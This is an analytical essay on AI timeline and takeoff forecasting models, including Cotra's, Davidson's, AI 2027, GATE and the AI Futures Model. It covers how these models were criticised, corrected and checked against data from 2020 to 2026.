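In the image-recognition paper that Cotra mainly relied on, the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, so efficiency multiplied by about 1.7 each year. She assumed slower progress than that. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task for which researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, and there was much more left to find at the frontier.

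Dividing the twelve orders of magnitude in the simplified version of her forecast by different growth rates, and counting from 2020, shows how much each choice of rate changed the forecast date.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Computing power per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, Cotra's figure | 2.8 | 2042 |
| 1.7, the image paper without her adjustment | 2.8 | 2038 |
| 3.0, Epoch AI's figure | 2.8 | 2033 |
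| 3.0, Epoch AI's figure | 3.6 | 2032 |

The full models give later dates because they assume that spending growth eventually slows. Cotra's adjustment accounts for only about four of the nine years between 2033 and 2042. The rest comes from the paper itself. The other evidence she knew of would not have helped, because a summary of progress in six fields gave halving times of 13 to 36 months, longer than the seven and a half months implied by threefold growth a year.

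Defenders of modelling can point out that the forecast's structure was sound. AI did improve mostly because companies used more computing power, and better software roughly multiplied its effect. Astral Codex Ten concludes that correcting two inputs, or even one, would have produced a forecast that still looked valuable six years later.

Critics can point out that one rough guess made the forecast dates inaccurate, much as nostalgebraist had warned. Cotra assigned a probability of less than 10% to AI arriving as early as the middle of current forecasts. She gave readers tools for changing the guess and seeing how much it mattered, but they could not learn from the model that it was wrong.

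One of her comparisons with the brain has also failed. She made separate estimates of the computation needed to train transformative AI, depending on whether it had to learn tasks lasting seconds, much longer, or years. AI now does most tasks that take people seconds but has not transformed the economy, which rules out the lowest of these estimates.

### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

Crox also put the new figures into Davidson's model, and Astral Codex Ten reports that this moved the model's AGI forecast to 2030. Crox made two changes, and the growth rates account for only about half of the shift.

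| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox averaged over faster and slower scenarios, which ranged from 2026 to 2035, and got 2030. He cut the computation needed for full automation by a factor of 5,000, from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, by guessing that the AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks and following Davidson's automation curve upward from there. Crox calls this the more debatable change. It replaces the figure Davidson took from the biological comparisons, so it is hard to say that this part of the structure survived.

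The higher growth rate also shortens takeoff. Davidson's effective FLOP gap of 10^4 takes about seven years to cross with growth of 3.6 times a year and about four years with growth of 10.7 times a year, not counting any help from AI or extra investment.

The revised date remains unconfirmed. Astral Codex Ten calls Cotra's original date wrong and the revised one plausible by comparing both with current forecasts, but many of those forecasters have read the same reports and use the same measurements. If AGI arrived in 2050, Cotra's growth rate would still have been wrong, but her original date would have been nearly right.

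The corrected rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. If computing power grows 3.6 times a year, the simple calculation gives 2034 for twofold annual algorithmic progress and 2028 for tenfold.

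Crox estimates that if recent growth in computing power continued, a company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to train each new generation of AI after about 2030. He therefore slows that growth in his central scenario, and slows it more in his conservative one. How much to slow it is also a judgement. In his fastest scenario, which has no slowdown, AI does every task by the end of 2026. That date is now weeks away, and the forecast is clearly wrong.

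### Running the AI 2027 model backwards

A forecast made in 2020 can be tested against events since then. The AI 2027 timelines model was published in April 2025, so a backcast is a quicker way to test it. In titotal's backcast, the model implied that AI was slowing research down in 2022.

The cause was the faulty interpolation of AI's speed-up of research. Let p be the share of the distance from early 2025 to the superhuman coder that AI has covered, so that p is 0 at the start, 1 at the end and negative for earlier years. The code calculated the speed-up, v, as

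v = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^p

Lifland had meant to apply the same kind of curve to the extra speed, v − 1, which grows 75-fold from 0.1 to 7.5:

v = 1 + 0.1 × 75^p

| p | Speed-up in the original code | Speed-up as intended |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The original formula gives a value below 1 when p is below about −0.05. At a value of 0.4, a doubling of the time horizon that takes seven months without AI would take nearly eighteen months, so the model could not have reproduced the progress that happened.

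With the correct formula, AI has almost no effect before 2025, and the backcast depends only on the time-horizon curve. In the superexponential version, each of the six doublings before early 2025 takes between 5 and 8.5 months. The average is 6.6 months, reasonably close to the long-run average of about seven that METR measured. A plain exponential curve with seven-month doublings also fits that long-run average, but it gives a very different date for a superhuman coder.

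The AI 2027 team could have found the mistake in an afternoon if they had run the backcast before publishing. But titotal could run it only because the team had published the code. The team accepted the correction in their *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

The table also shows that a good backcast is weak evidence about takeoff, because with the corrected formula AI's contribution before 2025 is close to 1 whatever happens later. METR gives this reason for not testing its own eight-parameter model on the past. Suppose AI did 37.5% of AI research in January 2026, the middle of the model's range, and effective compute had grown 10.7-fold in each of the two years before. AI would have done about 2.5% of research in January 2024 at the fast end of Kwa's range for automation, and about 16% at the slow end. Because people's labour counts for little in his equations,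 this difference changes total research output by only about 3%. The two settings differ by years in when AI reaches 99%, but nobody can measure past software progress nearly accurately enough to tell them apart.

The first year that can test this part of the models is 2026. METR's November estimate of progress at Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7, which was very unlikely under the AI Futures Model. It was also unexpected under Kwa's model, which puts the speedup in November 2026 at about 1.2 when every input is in the middle of its range. Kwa's model reaches 1.7 only when AI's starting share of the work, the speed of automation and the importance of labour are all close to their most favourable values. A speedup of 1.2 is still just within the range of METR's estimate.

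In December 2025, the AI Futures Project lengthened its forecast, partly because it expected AI to provide less help before full automation. Less than a year later, the amount of help AI was providing surprised the group. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

### Faster time horizons from 2024

Yudkowsky and others argued that sudden insights would make smooth curves useless for forecasting. At least three developments since 2020 could count as evidence for this, and the earliest is the faster improvement that began in 2024.

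The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI. METR's time horizons grew 40% faster after October 2024. Both changes came around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI published a fuller analysis of four measures, including an index of mathematical ability, in April 2026. Three of them jumped once when reasoning models appeared, then rose two to three times as fast as before. The fourth, a set of unusual programming problems, showed no acceleration. That test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. The acceleration may therefore partly reflect what companies chose to train for. The capabilities index and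 the time horizon could share this bias, which makes their agreement less convincing.

Most published models could have represented the change. In Davidson's model, a user could have switched on the option that lets computation used to run AI replace computation used to train it. A modeller with a time-horizon curve could have shortened the doubling time. But no published model had forecast that the change would come in 2024. The AI 2027 timelines model started from a fast doubling time because METR's data already showed one, and its superexponential curve continued the acceleration.

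The forecasters have kept revising their estimates since. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered the horizon he thought an AI would need to automate coding from three years to one. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

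Astral Codex Ten doubts that the 2024 change was the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind, and thinks it was probably too small to matter in a forecast covering twelve orders of magnitude. That seems right for Cotra's report, which didn't track time horizons, but it is less reassuring for the AI Futures Model, whose main early anchor was the time horizon.

### The acceleration in pretraining loss

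Companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should use the loss as a shared measure of progress.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used data on 13 models to calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI had measured all the models on the same unseen text, taken from its own code.

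Some of the recent progress may be catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used computing power that was already available. If so, AI itself could have contributed little to the progress.

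Delayed research could explain why the break is so sharp, but no one could confirm this until the fast rate fell. If the loss fell at the slow rate from early 2022 to February 2026 and at the fast rate from then until November, it fell by roughly 0.043 a year on average. That is twice the earlier rate, so progress sped up even if part of the gain arrived late. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of unseen text is small.

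Other measures don't show the break. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), on the Swedish site Techkoll, reports a METR research note from December 5 on why the loss broke its trend while Epoch AI's index and METR's own did not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use extra output when they work on a problem. The 2024 change shows the opposite pattern. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capabilities index. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

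This is a problem for most takeoff models, because they use a single number, effective compute, to represent how good AI is. A modeller could reproduce the 2026 break in any of them by raising software efficiency by hand for that year, and models with AI feedback produce some acceleration without this change. But none can represent a year in which pretraining leaps ahead while general ability stays on its trend, because both depend on the same number. No published takeoff model forecast the loss. Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Takeoff models need this link between a measure of training and what AI can do, and their modellers have to guess it.

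### Mathematics in 2026

AI's progress in mathematics looked more sudden to outsiders. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By late November, as gw mentions, an OpenAI model had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for how fluids flow.

An open problem is either solved or not, so steady improvement looks like a jump on the day an AI first becomes good enough to solve one. Missiles similarly became able to cross the Atlantic suddenly, after years of steady growth in range. The mathematics index that Epoch AI examined had been rising faster since the arrival of reasoning models, which suggests that some of the progress was visible beforehand. But no one could have used the index to predict what score an AI would need to solve a problem that mathematicians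 had failed to solve for decades.

Davidson's model could represent AI's 2026 results in mathematics as AI reaching the computation needed for one group of tasks. But the model weights tasks by pay, so automating all of research mathematics would add only a tiny amount to the share of tasks automated. It also doesn't specify the order in which tasks are automated. A user would have concluded in 2026 that AGI was almost here if they had put mathematical research among the last tasks, but very little if they had put it early. The AI Futures Model and METR's model track coding and AI research, so they don't represent mathematics separately. None of the three models forecast these results.

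Pachocki expects a similar burst of discoveries in AI training methods, perhaps as early as 2027, which would bear directly on takeoff. But checking a proof takes little computing power, and an AI can try many proofs on the computers it has. Testing a new training method requires a training run, and people disagree about how much a shortage of computing power for such runs would limit how fast software could improve itself.

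### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 made dated predictions, including numbers, and several people have checked them.

| When | Who checked | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | An outside reader | Predictions for mid-2025 | About a month behind |
| February 2026 | AI Futures Project | Numbers for 2025 | 65% of the predicted pace |
| August 2026 | AI Futures Project | The scenario's overall pace | 70–90% |
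| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI's speed-up of AI research | Five months ahead |

The earliest of these reviews, *Checking in on AI-2027*, judged that the scenario was substantially right about mid-2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's own team at the AI Futures Project, gave a harsher assessment. It covered events only to the end of 2025, so it did not include the models that impressed Kokotajlo a few weeks later.

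One of the low marks shows how difficult grading is. In early 2025 the AI Futures Project overestimated how much AI was already speeding up engineers. By its revised estimate, the speed-up reached about that level only at the end of the year. Compared with the scenario this looks like no progress, although AI had become considerably more useful. The group thought the grade was arguably unfairly harsh.

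The team expected progress to be slower than in the scenario, since Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own median forecasts were later than the scenario's date. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace therefore counts against the scenario's dates more than against the team's forecasts.

The November result compares only AI's contribution to the speed of research, and it uses METR's estimate, which has a wide plausible range. It does not show that the whole scenario went from behind schedule to ahead of it in three months. But this contribution matters most for the rest of the scenario, because it drives everything after the superhuman coder.

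None of the graded predictions cover the part of the scenario in which AI takes over research, which is set in 2027 and cannot be checked yet. If every prediction for 2025 and 2026 had been exactly right, that would be good evidence about when coding will be automated but weak evidence about how fast AI will progress afterwards.

### What 2026 says about takeoff

Some evidence from before full automation is relevant to takeoff, though less so than to when automation will happen. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the findings on Anthropic as a strong reason to expect AI research to be automated sooner and a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. He divides the feedback loop into three links, holding computing power fixed.

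| Link | Evidence from Anthropic | How Davidson's view changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI provides more research labour | Labour grew quickly while AI's score on a capabilities index rose by about two years' normal progress | Much stronger |
| More labour produces more research effort | Progress roughly doubled although training compute did not grow faster | Slightly stronger |
| More research effort produces better AI | Some progress came more easily than before, for reasons other than AI | A bit stronger |

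The disagreement about computing power concerns the middle link. Davidson thinks the evidence counts only against the most extreme position, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. He finds it more plausible that limited computing power would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and no speed-up at Anthropic has come near that cap.

Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. If this is right, and labour and computing matter equally at the start, a calculation with the substitution parameter ρ shows that a speed-up of this size can settle little.

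| ρ | Speed-up from four times the labour | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 1.9 | 32 |

METR's estimate allows for anything between about 1.2 and 2.4, so it fits all three rows, although they describe very different takeoffs.

People also disagree about whether AI caused the acceleration. In November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes, that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up only once, by about a factor of two: OpenAI in 2024, with reasoning models, and Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, which were not good enough then. Anthropic might simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

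METR's view that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration deserves extra weight because it rests partly on internal evidence, but nostalgebraist's explanation fits the public scores and gives a single cause for both companies. Davidson argues that anyone who doubts AI's role should conclude that research effort now produces more progress than before, unless hiring or growth in computing for experiments also sped up. That conclusion doesn't follow if the gain came from switching to a new training method, because a company can make that switch only once. A better test would be whether Anthropic's progress keeps accelerating after the gains from reinforcement learning have had time to level off.

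Lifland and colleagues are more confident than Davidson that an explosion is coming. Their November forecast uses, among other methods, a small model of Davidson's that predicts superintelligence in about a year if software progress can accelerate without more computers. Davidson says this question "could still go either way". He adds that progress would become much faster after full automation even if it did not keep accelerating.

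## How modelling practice has changed since 2013

Titotal could run the AI 2027 timelines model backwards because the forecasters had published its code, and readers could check the scenario's predictions because it contained dates and numbers. Neither was possible with Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, which posed questions and computed little. The AI Futures Project counts that paper, along with Christiano's essay arguing that takeoff would be slow, among the "qualitative arguments or oversimplified calculations" about takeoff.

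### Spreadsheets, code and playgrounds

Cotra released her 2020 report as a draft, asked for comments, and supplied a spreadsheet that readers could copy and refill with their own figures. She probably built a model her colleagues could dispute line by line because she worked for a funder that had to decide how to spend its money. Earlier forecasters who reasoned from the speed of the brain are mostly remembered for a single date. Moravec's was 2010, which he changed to 2040 in 1999. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has kept to 2028 since about 2001.

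Davidson's 2023 model included AI that helps to develop AI, which Cotra's calculation lacked. Davidson seems to have added it to fill that gap rather than in response to evidence, since almost no data on automated research existed at the time.

He also published the code, outside reviewers' comments and a playground, a website where anyone can change a parameter and see the charts update. A playground is most useful to two people who disagree, because they can each enter their own values and then swap them one at a time to find the input that accounts for most of the difference. This is close to the table of assumptions and outcomes that Yudkowsky wanted, except that users can produce each row when they need it.

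A playground limits critics in three ways. Users can't change the equations, so the critic of Davidson's automation curve had to read the code to find out how the model linked easy tasks to hard ones, and then rewrite it. Users also can't add a quantity that the modeller left out. Someone who expects a shortage of training data to slow progress has to lower some other parameter instead, which gives that parameter a meaning its equation wasn't designed for. And anyone who changes one of the model's 66 inputs accepts Davidson's guesses for the other 65, usually without having looked at them.

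### GATE

Epoch AI published GATE in March 2025 in a paper by Ege Erdil and co-authors, again with an interactive website. The model has three connected parts:

1. A model of AI development, in which spending on chips, hardware research and software research determines effective compute.
2. A model of automation, in which training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the remaining computers determine how much of that work it does.
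3. A model of the economy, in which people and AI produce goods, and some of the output pays for more factories, chips and research.

The parts form a loop. Automation raises output, higher output pays for more computing power, and more computing power leads to further automation.

GATE's main advance on Davidson's model is that it calculates investment. Davidson wrote a rule by which investors "wake up" once AI can do 6% of tasks. In GATE, a planner weighs consuming more now against having a larger economy later, and pays extra for expanding very fast. A user who doubts that AI will pay off can therefore lower the payoff by changing a parameter, and investment will fall.

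Erdil and his co-authors say they built the model to combine compute-based AI forecasting, automation and growth economics, which earlier work had not done. They wanted to teach economists about AI development and AI researchers some economics, and they offer the website for exploring scenarios and policies. Growth economists had developed their part of the theory long before, so this change in modelling owes more to existing theory than to critics or new measurements.

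The weakest part of GATE is its estimate of the training requirement for AGI, which, according to the AI Futures Project, uses the same brain-based method as Cotra and Davidson. With its median parameters, GATE predicts AGI in 2034, but anyone who rejects comparisons with the brain has little reason to accept that date, however good the economics is. The AI Futures Project adds that neither Davidson nor GATE's builders claim that their models are good at describing progress after AI has taken over research, which is the period that matters most in a takeoff.

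Another problem is that the planner in GATE's basic version knows in advance how automation will unfold, so it invests based on returns that real investors could only guess at. With default settings, it initially spends far more on AI than companies do. GATE is therefore better at showing how much investment might be worthwhile than at predicting how much there will be. Lifland has said that he disagrees to some extent with GATE's framework, not just its parameter values, and nostalgebraist has a similar disagreement with Lifland's framework.

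### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project replaced the brain comparison with measured performance because new data became available. Lifland told AXRP that in 2024 Kokotajlo knew of no benchmark that people could extrapolate much past 2026, because AI would soon reach the top score on all of them. METR then published its time horizons, which in principle have no top score. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project wrote that such trends were now better evidence about the compute AGI needs than any comparison with the brain.

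The method works backwards from a target. A forecaster chooses the time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's coding staff, counts the doublings between today's horizon and the target, and adds up the effective compute each doubling requires. If the next doubling takes g orders of magnitude of effective compute and each later one takes d times as much as the one before, n doublings take

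g × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

orders of magnitude. Suppose that the horizon is four hours, that the target is a working year of 2,000 hours, and that a doubling currently takes a third of an order of magnitude. The target is about nine doublings away. With d at 0.92, the median in the December model, nine doublings require about 160 times today's effective compute. With d at 1, they require 1,000 times. The brain no longer appears in the calculation, but the disputed parameter d does a similar job.

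A single model now covers the whole period from today's AI to superintelligence. In stage one, AI learns to do all the coding. In stage two, its research taste rises to the level of the best human researcher. In stage three, AI improves itself without people. The same equations apply throughout, so a user's assumptions about progress before full automation also affect the takeoff.

The AI 2027 forecasts used two separate models, and the takeoff model held computing power fixed. Under that assumption, software progress either accelerates to superintelligence or gets slower and slower, so the forecast contained many very short takeoffs and many very long ones. In the new model, companies keep buying computers, so a run in which software progress stalls can still reach superintelligence some years later. The project therefore gives less probability to both extremes than it did in April 2025.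 It also no longer needs some of the adjustments that Davidson and Houlden made to r by hand, because the new model's equations already include computing power and its growth.

The forecasters based some of the 33 parameters on data and describe the rest as intuitive guesses. For example, they estimated how fast research taste improves from how quickly AI had passed through the range of human performance on various other measures. Some definitions are also less precise than the model's numbers suggest. Superintelligence arrives when AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, but the forecasters say they calculate such milestones of general ability only very roughly.

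Visitors to the project's website can enter their own settings, including structural ones, which is an improvement on Davidson's playground. They can replace the superexponential curve with an exponential one, or with one on which each doubling takes longer than the last. A reader of titotal's critique tried this and concluded that titotal had identified the crucial parameter. Kokotajlo ran the same test in December 2025. With his other parameters unchanged, switching to the exponential curve moved his date for full coding automation five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the date was 2030.

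A critic still has to write code to change how research taste feeds back into software in a model, or how the model distinguishes a superhuman researcher from an AI that is expert at everything.

### Paying for criticism

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) asked readers to argue with their scenario and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. The team also offered to pay for criticism of its model because it expected errors. According to the *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, it paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, who had raised problems earlier but never wrote a long article about them.

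Nobody can tell whether the money prompted Johnson or titotal. Titotal's article is very long, and $500 would be poor pay for the hours it must have taken. Publishing the code probably mattered more, since both worked by running or editing it. Even so, the payments showed outsiders that the team wanted to hear about mistakes.

The prizes for alternative scenarios achieved less. Titotal entered a scenario called "Slopworld" but said it wasn't a forecast. Lifland told AXRP that the entries were less exciting than the team had hoped and that AI 2027 had led to disappointingly little good work by others, given how much attention it received.

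Reviewing other people's models has become more productive. Lifland reviewed Davidson's model when starting out as a forecaster, and it later inspired many of the choices in his own. Published numbers also let people quickly find the source of a disagreement. Kokotajlo disagreed strongly with a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI, and traced the difference to Sanders's assumption that running transformative AI would take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computation than running GPT-4. Lifland now advises newcomers to pick the parameter they think the AI Futures Project got most wrong and explain why.

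### What prompted each change

The forecasters have explained most of their changes since April 2025.

| Change | When | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected formula for AI's help with research | 2025 | Titotal's critique |
| More attention to simulated trajectories and backcasts | 2025 | Titotal's critique |
| Diminishing returns to software research | December 2025 | The forecasters realised that the old model ignored them |
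| Shorter doubling time for time horizons | April 2026 | METR's revised measurements and results from newer AI |
| Coding uplift and revenue as alternatives to time horizons | August 2026 | The forecasters' dissatisfaction with time horizons |
| Time needed to retrain AI during takeoff | August 2026 | A wish to improve takeoff estimates and to study limits on computing |
| Dropping simulations that don't match the present | November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic |

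By this account, criticism led to corrections and better checking, while new data mostly changed the models' inputs. The forecasters started most of the changes to the equations, though they may have been responding to objections they don't mention.

Titotal's point about trajectories had the largest later effect. A trajectory is everything a single simulation predicts, including each month's time horizon and coding uplift as well as the final date. The AI 2027 team had not looked closely at trajectories before publishing. After the team corrected the formula, the superexponential version matched past time horizons well, but the *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes that this was luck.

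By November 2026, forecasters were using simulated trajectories to make forecasts, which is impossible with a model that gives only a final date. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold that month. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast dates moved later. The May condition excluded slower paths, such as a rise from 1.5 to 1.7, but most of the simulations that had reached 1.7 by November were growing faster than a rise from 1.2 would imply, and it excluded those too.

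In April 2026 the AI Futures Project tentatively promised quarterly updates, and it has published in April, August and November. The August update, "Q2.5", was late because the team was finishing another scenario and a proposal for regulation. Frequent updates make it harder for forecasters to forget an old prediction, but leave less time for checking. Lifland and colleagues published the November update quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that it might contain errors.

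### Keeping the model and the forecaster apart

Cotra's readers had to work out how much she believed her spreadsheet's results. Since December 2025, the AI Futures Project has published its model's output next to each forecaster's own view, with a supplement listing the adjustments Lifland considered. The project had seen readers confuse model outputs with forecasters' views, and journalists had attributed Lifland's parameters to Kokotajlo.

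The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives three personal forecasts of the dates by which full coding automation has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening.

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three start from the same equations, but their medians differ by more than two years and their 90% dates by forty years. Publishing only an average would have hidden these differences.

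One online critic wants forecasters to go further and report a range as their median, such as 40 to 50, when they can give no reason to prefer one end over the other. Lifland agreed that nobody can estimate the parameters precisely, but didn't think this made the work less valuable. Presenting three forecasts side by side is a crude version of the critic's approach, although each forecaster still chose a single number for every input.

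The same update clarified that all the forecasts now assume the fastest technically feasible progress. Some forecasters had already been assuming this, but the project's documentation had implied that its forecasts allowed for governments slowing companies down. The earlier dates may therefore not be comparable with each other.

### Adding mechanisms

Modellers can respond to criticism that a model omits something by adding it. The December model used only time horizons to estimate how much effective compute full coding automation requires. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that coding uplift would be a much better trend if anyone had the data. He also worried that METR would have to stop measuring horizons by 2027, because long tasks are expensive to build and to test on people. In August the project added both uplift and revenue.

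Revenue is the simpler of the two. The project found that the leading AI company's yearly revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. Each forecaster guesses what revenue a company would have when AI can do all its coding, and the model calculates when the index will reach the matching level. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

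Coding uplift connects to a part of the model that already existed. Three numbers determine how AI takes over coding:

1. the uplift today
2. how widely coding tasks differ in difficulty
3. the effective compute at which AI can do them all

In the time-horizon and revenue versions, the third number comes from an outside trend. In the uplift version, forecasters enter the current growth rate of uplift, and the model calculates the level of effective compute at which the last tasks are automated.

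Predicted uplift depends on the shape of the automation curve. METR's simpler model has a curve that can be written as f = x / (1 + x), where f is the share of tasks AI can do and x rises with effective compute. On that curve AI never does every task. The AI Futures Model uses a similar S-shaped curve with a ceiling slightly above 100%, because its builders think AI will eventually do all coding tasks better than people. The table compares the uplift each curve gives in METR's formula, 1 / (1 − f), using 105% as an illustrative ceiling for the second curve.

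| x | Uplift with a ceiling of 100% | Uplift with a ceiling of 105% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 22 |
| 15 | 16 | 64 |
| 20 | 21 | Unlimited, since AI does every task |

The two curves are almost identical until AI has doubled the speed of coding, and current data are not enough to distinguish them. Later they diverge completely. The reason for preferring the higher ceiling is a belief about what AI will eventually be able to do, and it closely resembles the reason for preferring the superexponential curve.

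Other modellers have added mechanisms that slow takeoff. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's forecasting page, *The future of AI*, argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research. Millions of AI researchers can't always split up a problem, because some steps have to wait for others. The AI Futures Project's new allowance for training time also slows takeoff.

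Each addition to a model is also another place where mistakes can go unnoticed. To make simulation easier, the December model treated the current rate of progress as if people alone were producing it. This became false as AI began to help noticeably, and would have made the forecasts too early. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports the correction. The project had also corrected some of its charts soon after publishing the December results, which made its forecast dates for a superhuman coder slightly later and its forecast takeoff slightly slower.

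### Removing parameters

Thomas Kwa at METR instead cut the model to eight parameters. The AI Futures Project did something similar in August 2026 with its three-number extrapolation of coding uplift, which its forecasters call the best simple model for predicting when AI will automate coding. They used it to explain the full model, whose results were similar. The two differ slightly in their uplift when coding becomes fully automated: the full model's median case puts it at 32, while Kokotajlo used 20 in the simple one.

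In November, after the full model had failed to predict AI's effect at Anthropic, the forecasters relied much more on simple models, most of which ignore further acceleration from automation. One of these extends the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line and forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. The full model, once filtered, forecasts February 2027, partly because it includes that acceleration and partly because it usually starts from a higher level of taste. Readers can see why the two forecasts differ, which would be hard if both models had 33 parameters.

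A small model is easier to check and its inputs are easier to dispute, but the modeller has to decide what to leave out. Kwa omitted research taste, and in the resulting model software alone could never cause an explosion. A large model can include taste, but it needs an estimate of how fast taste improves, which researchers are only starting to measure. Critics who complained about missing factors have more reason to like large models, and those who complained about unmeasurable parameters have more reason to like small ones. Publishing both, as the AI Futures Project now does, lets readers see which conclusions still hold in the simpler model. It doesn't test the assumptions the two share, and the project's straight-line calculation is a simplified version of its full model.

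### Justifying the structure

Johnson had asked the AI 2027 team to state up front, rather than in appendices, the assumptions that most constrained its forecast, and to publish tests showing what happened when each one changed. He thought two accelerating terms, the superexponential curve and the speed-up from AI research, determined the headline result almost by themselves. Lifland agreed that more such tests would have been better, but said they would have taken a lot longer and probably wouldn't have changed the team's view of how plausible AGI by 2027 was.

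The project later published some of these tests. With every parameter at its median, the original model's forecast for a superhuman coder was January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. The 20-month difference is large for a forecast less than two years ahead, so Johnson was right that the curve belonged in the headline.

The forecasters now explain their main choices at length and say which numbers are guesses. Their reasons have also made them more confident in some assumptions. Lifland has raised the weight he gives the superexponential curve from 45% in the original model to about 90%, because of arguments that titotal had pressed him to spell out.

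Other parts of the structure have had much less attention. As Tadepalli pointed out, the model still treats the step from superhuman AI researcher to expert in every field as one more stage of AI research. It also still puts ability on a single scale. In August 2026 the forecasters wrote that treating training compute as the one number that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught", and changed their website to show the Epoch Capabilities Index first. But the model calculates the index directly from effective compute, with each tenfold increase adding the same number of points, so the underlying assumption has not changed.

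### Checking models against data

The forecasters now run backcasts, grade their own scenario and report results that surprise them, which is most of the checking that critics asked for. In 2020, readers who wanted to compare Cotra's growth rates with what happened had to collect the data themselves, as Crox did five years later.

The data are now in dispute too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared forecasts with figures OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. METR-style time horizons converted from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the AI 2027 scenario were 111 and 114 times as long. Naam thinks real research is much messier than benchmark tasks. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more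 slowly from June to October 2026 than either forecast implied.

If the ratio of benchmark horizons to real-work horizons is constant, the problem is manageable. Benchmark horizons 33 times too long mean about five more doublings before AI can do the real work, or about 20 months at Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time, and less if the doublings get shorter. A growing ratio would be much worse for the forecasters, because progress on the benchmark would then be weak evidence of progress at work. Four months of data from one company can't establish that the ratio is growing.

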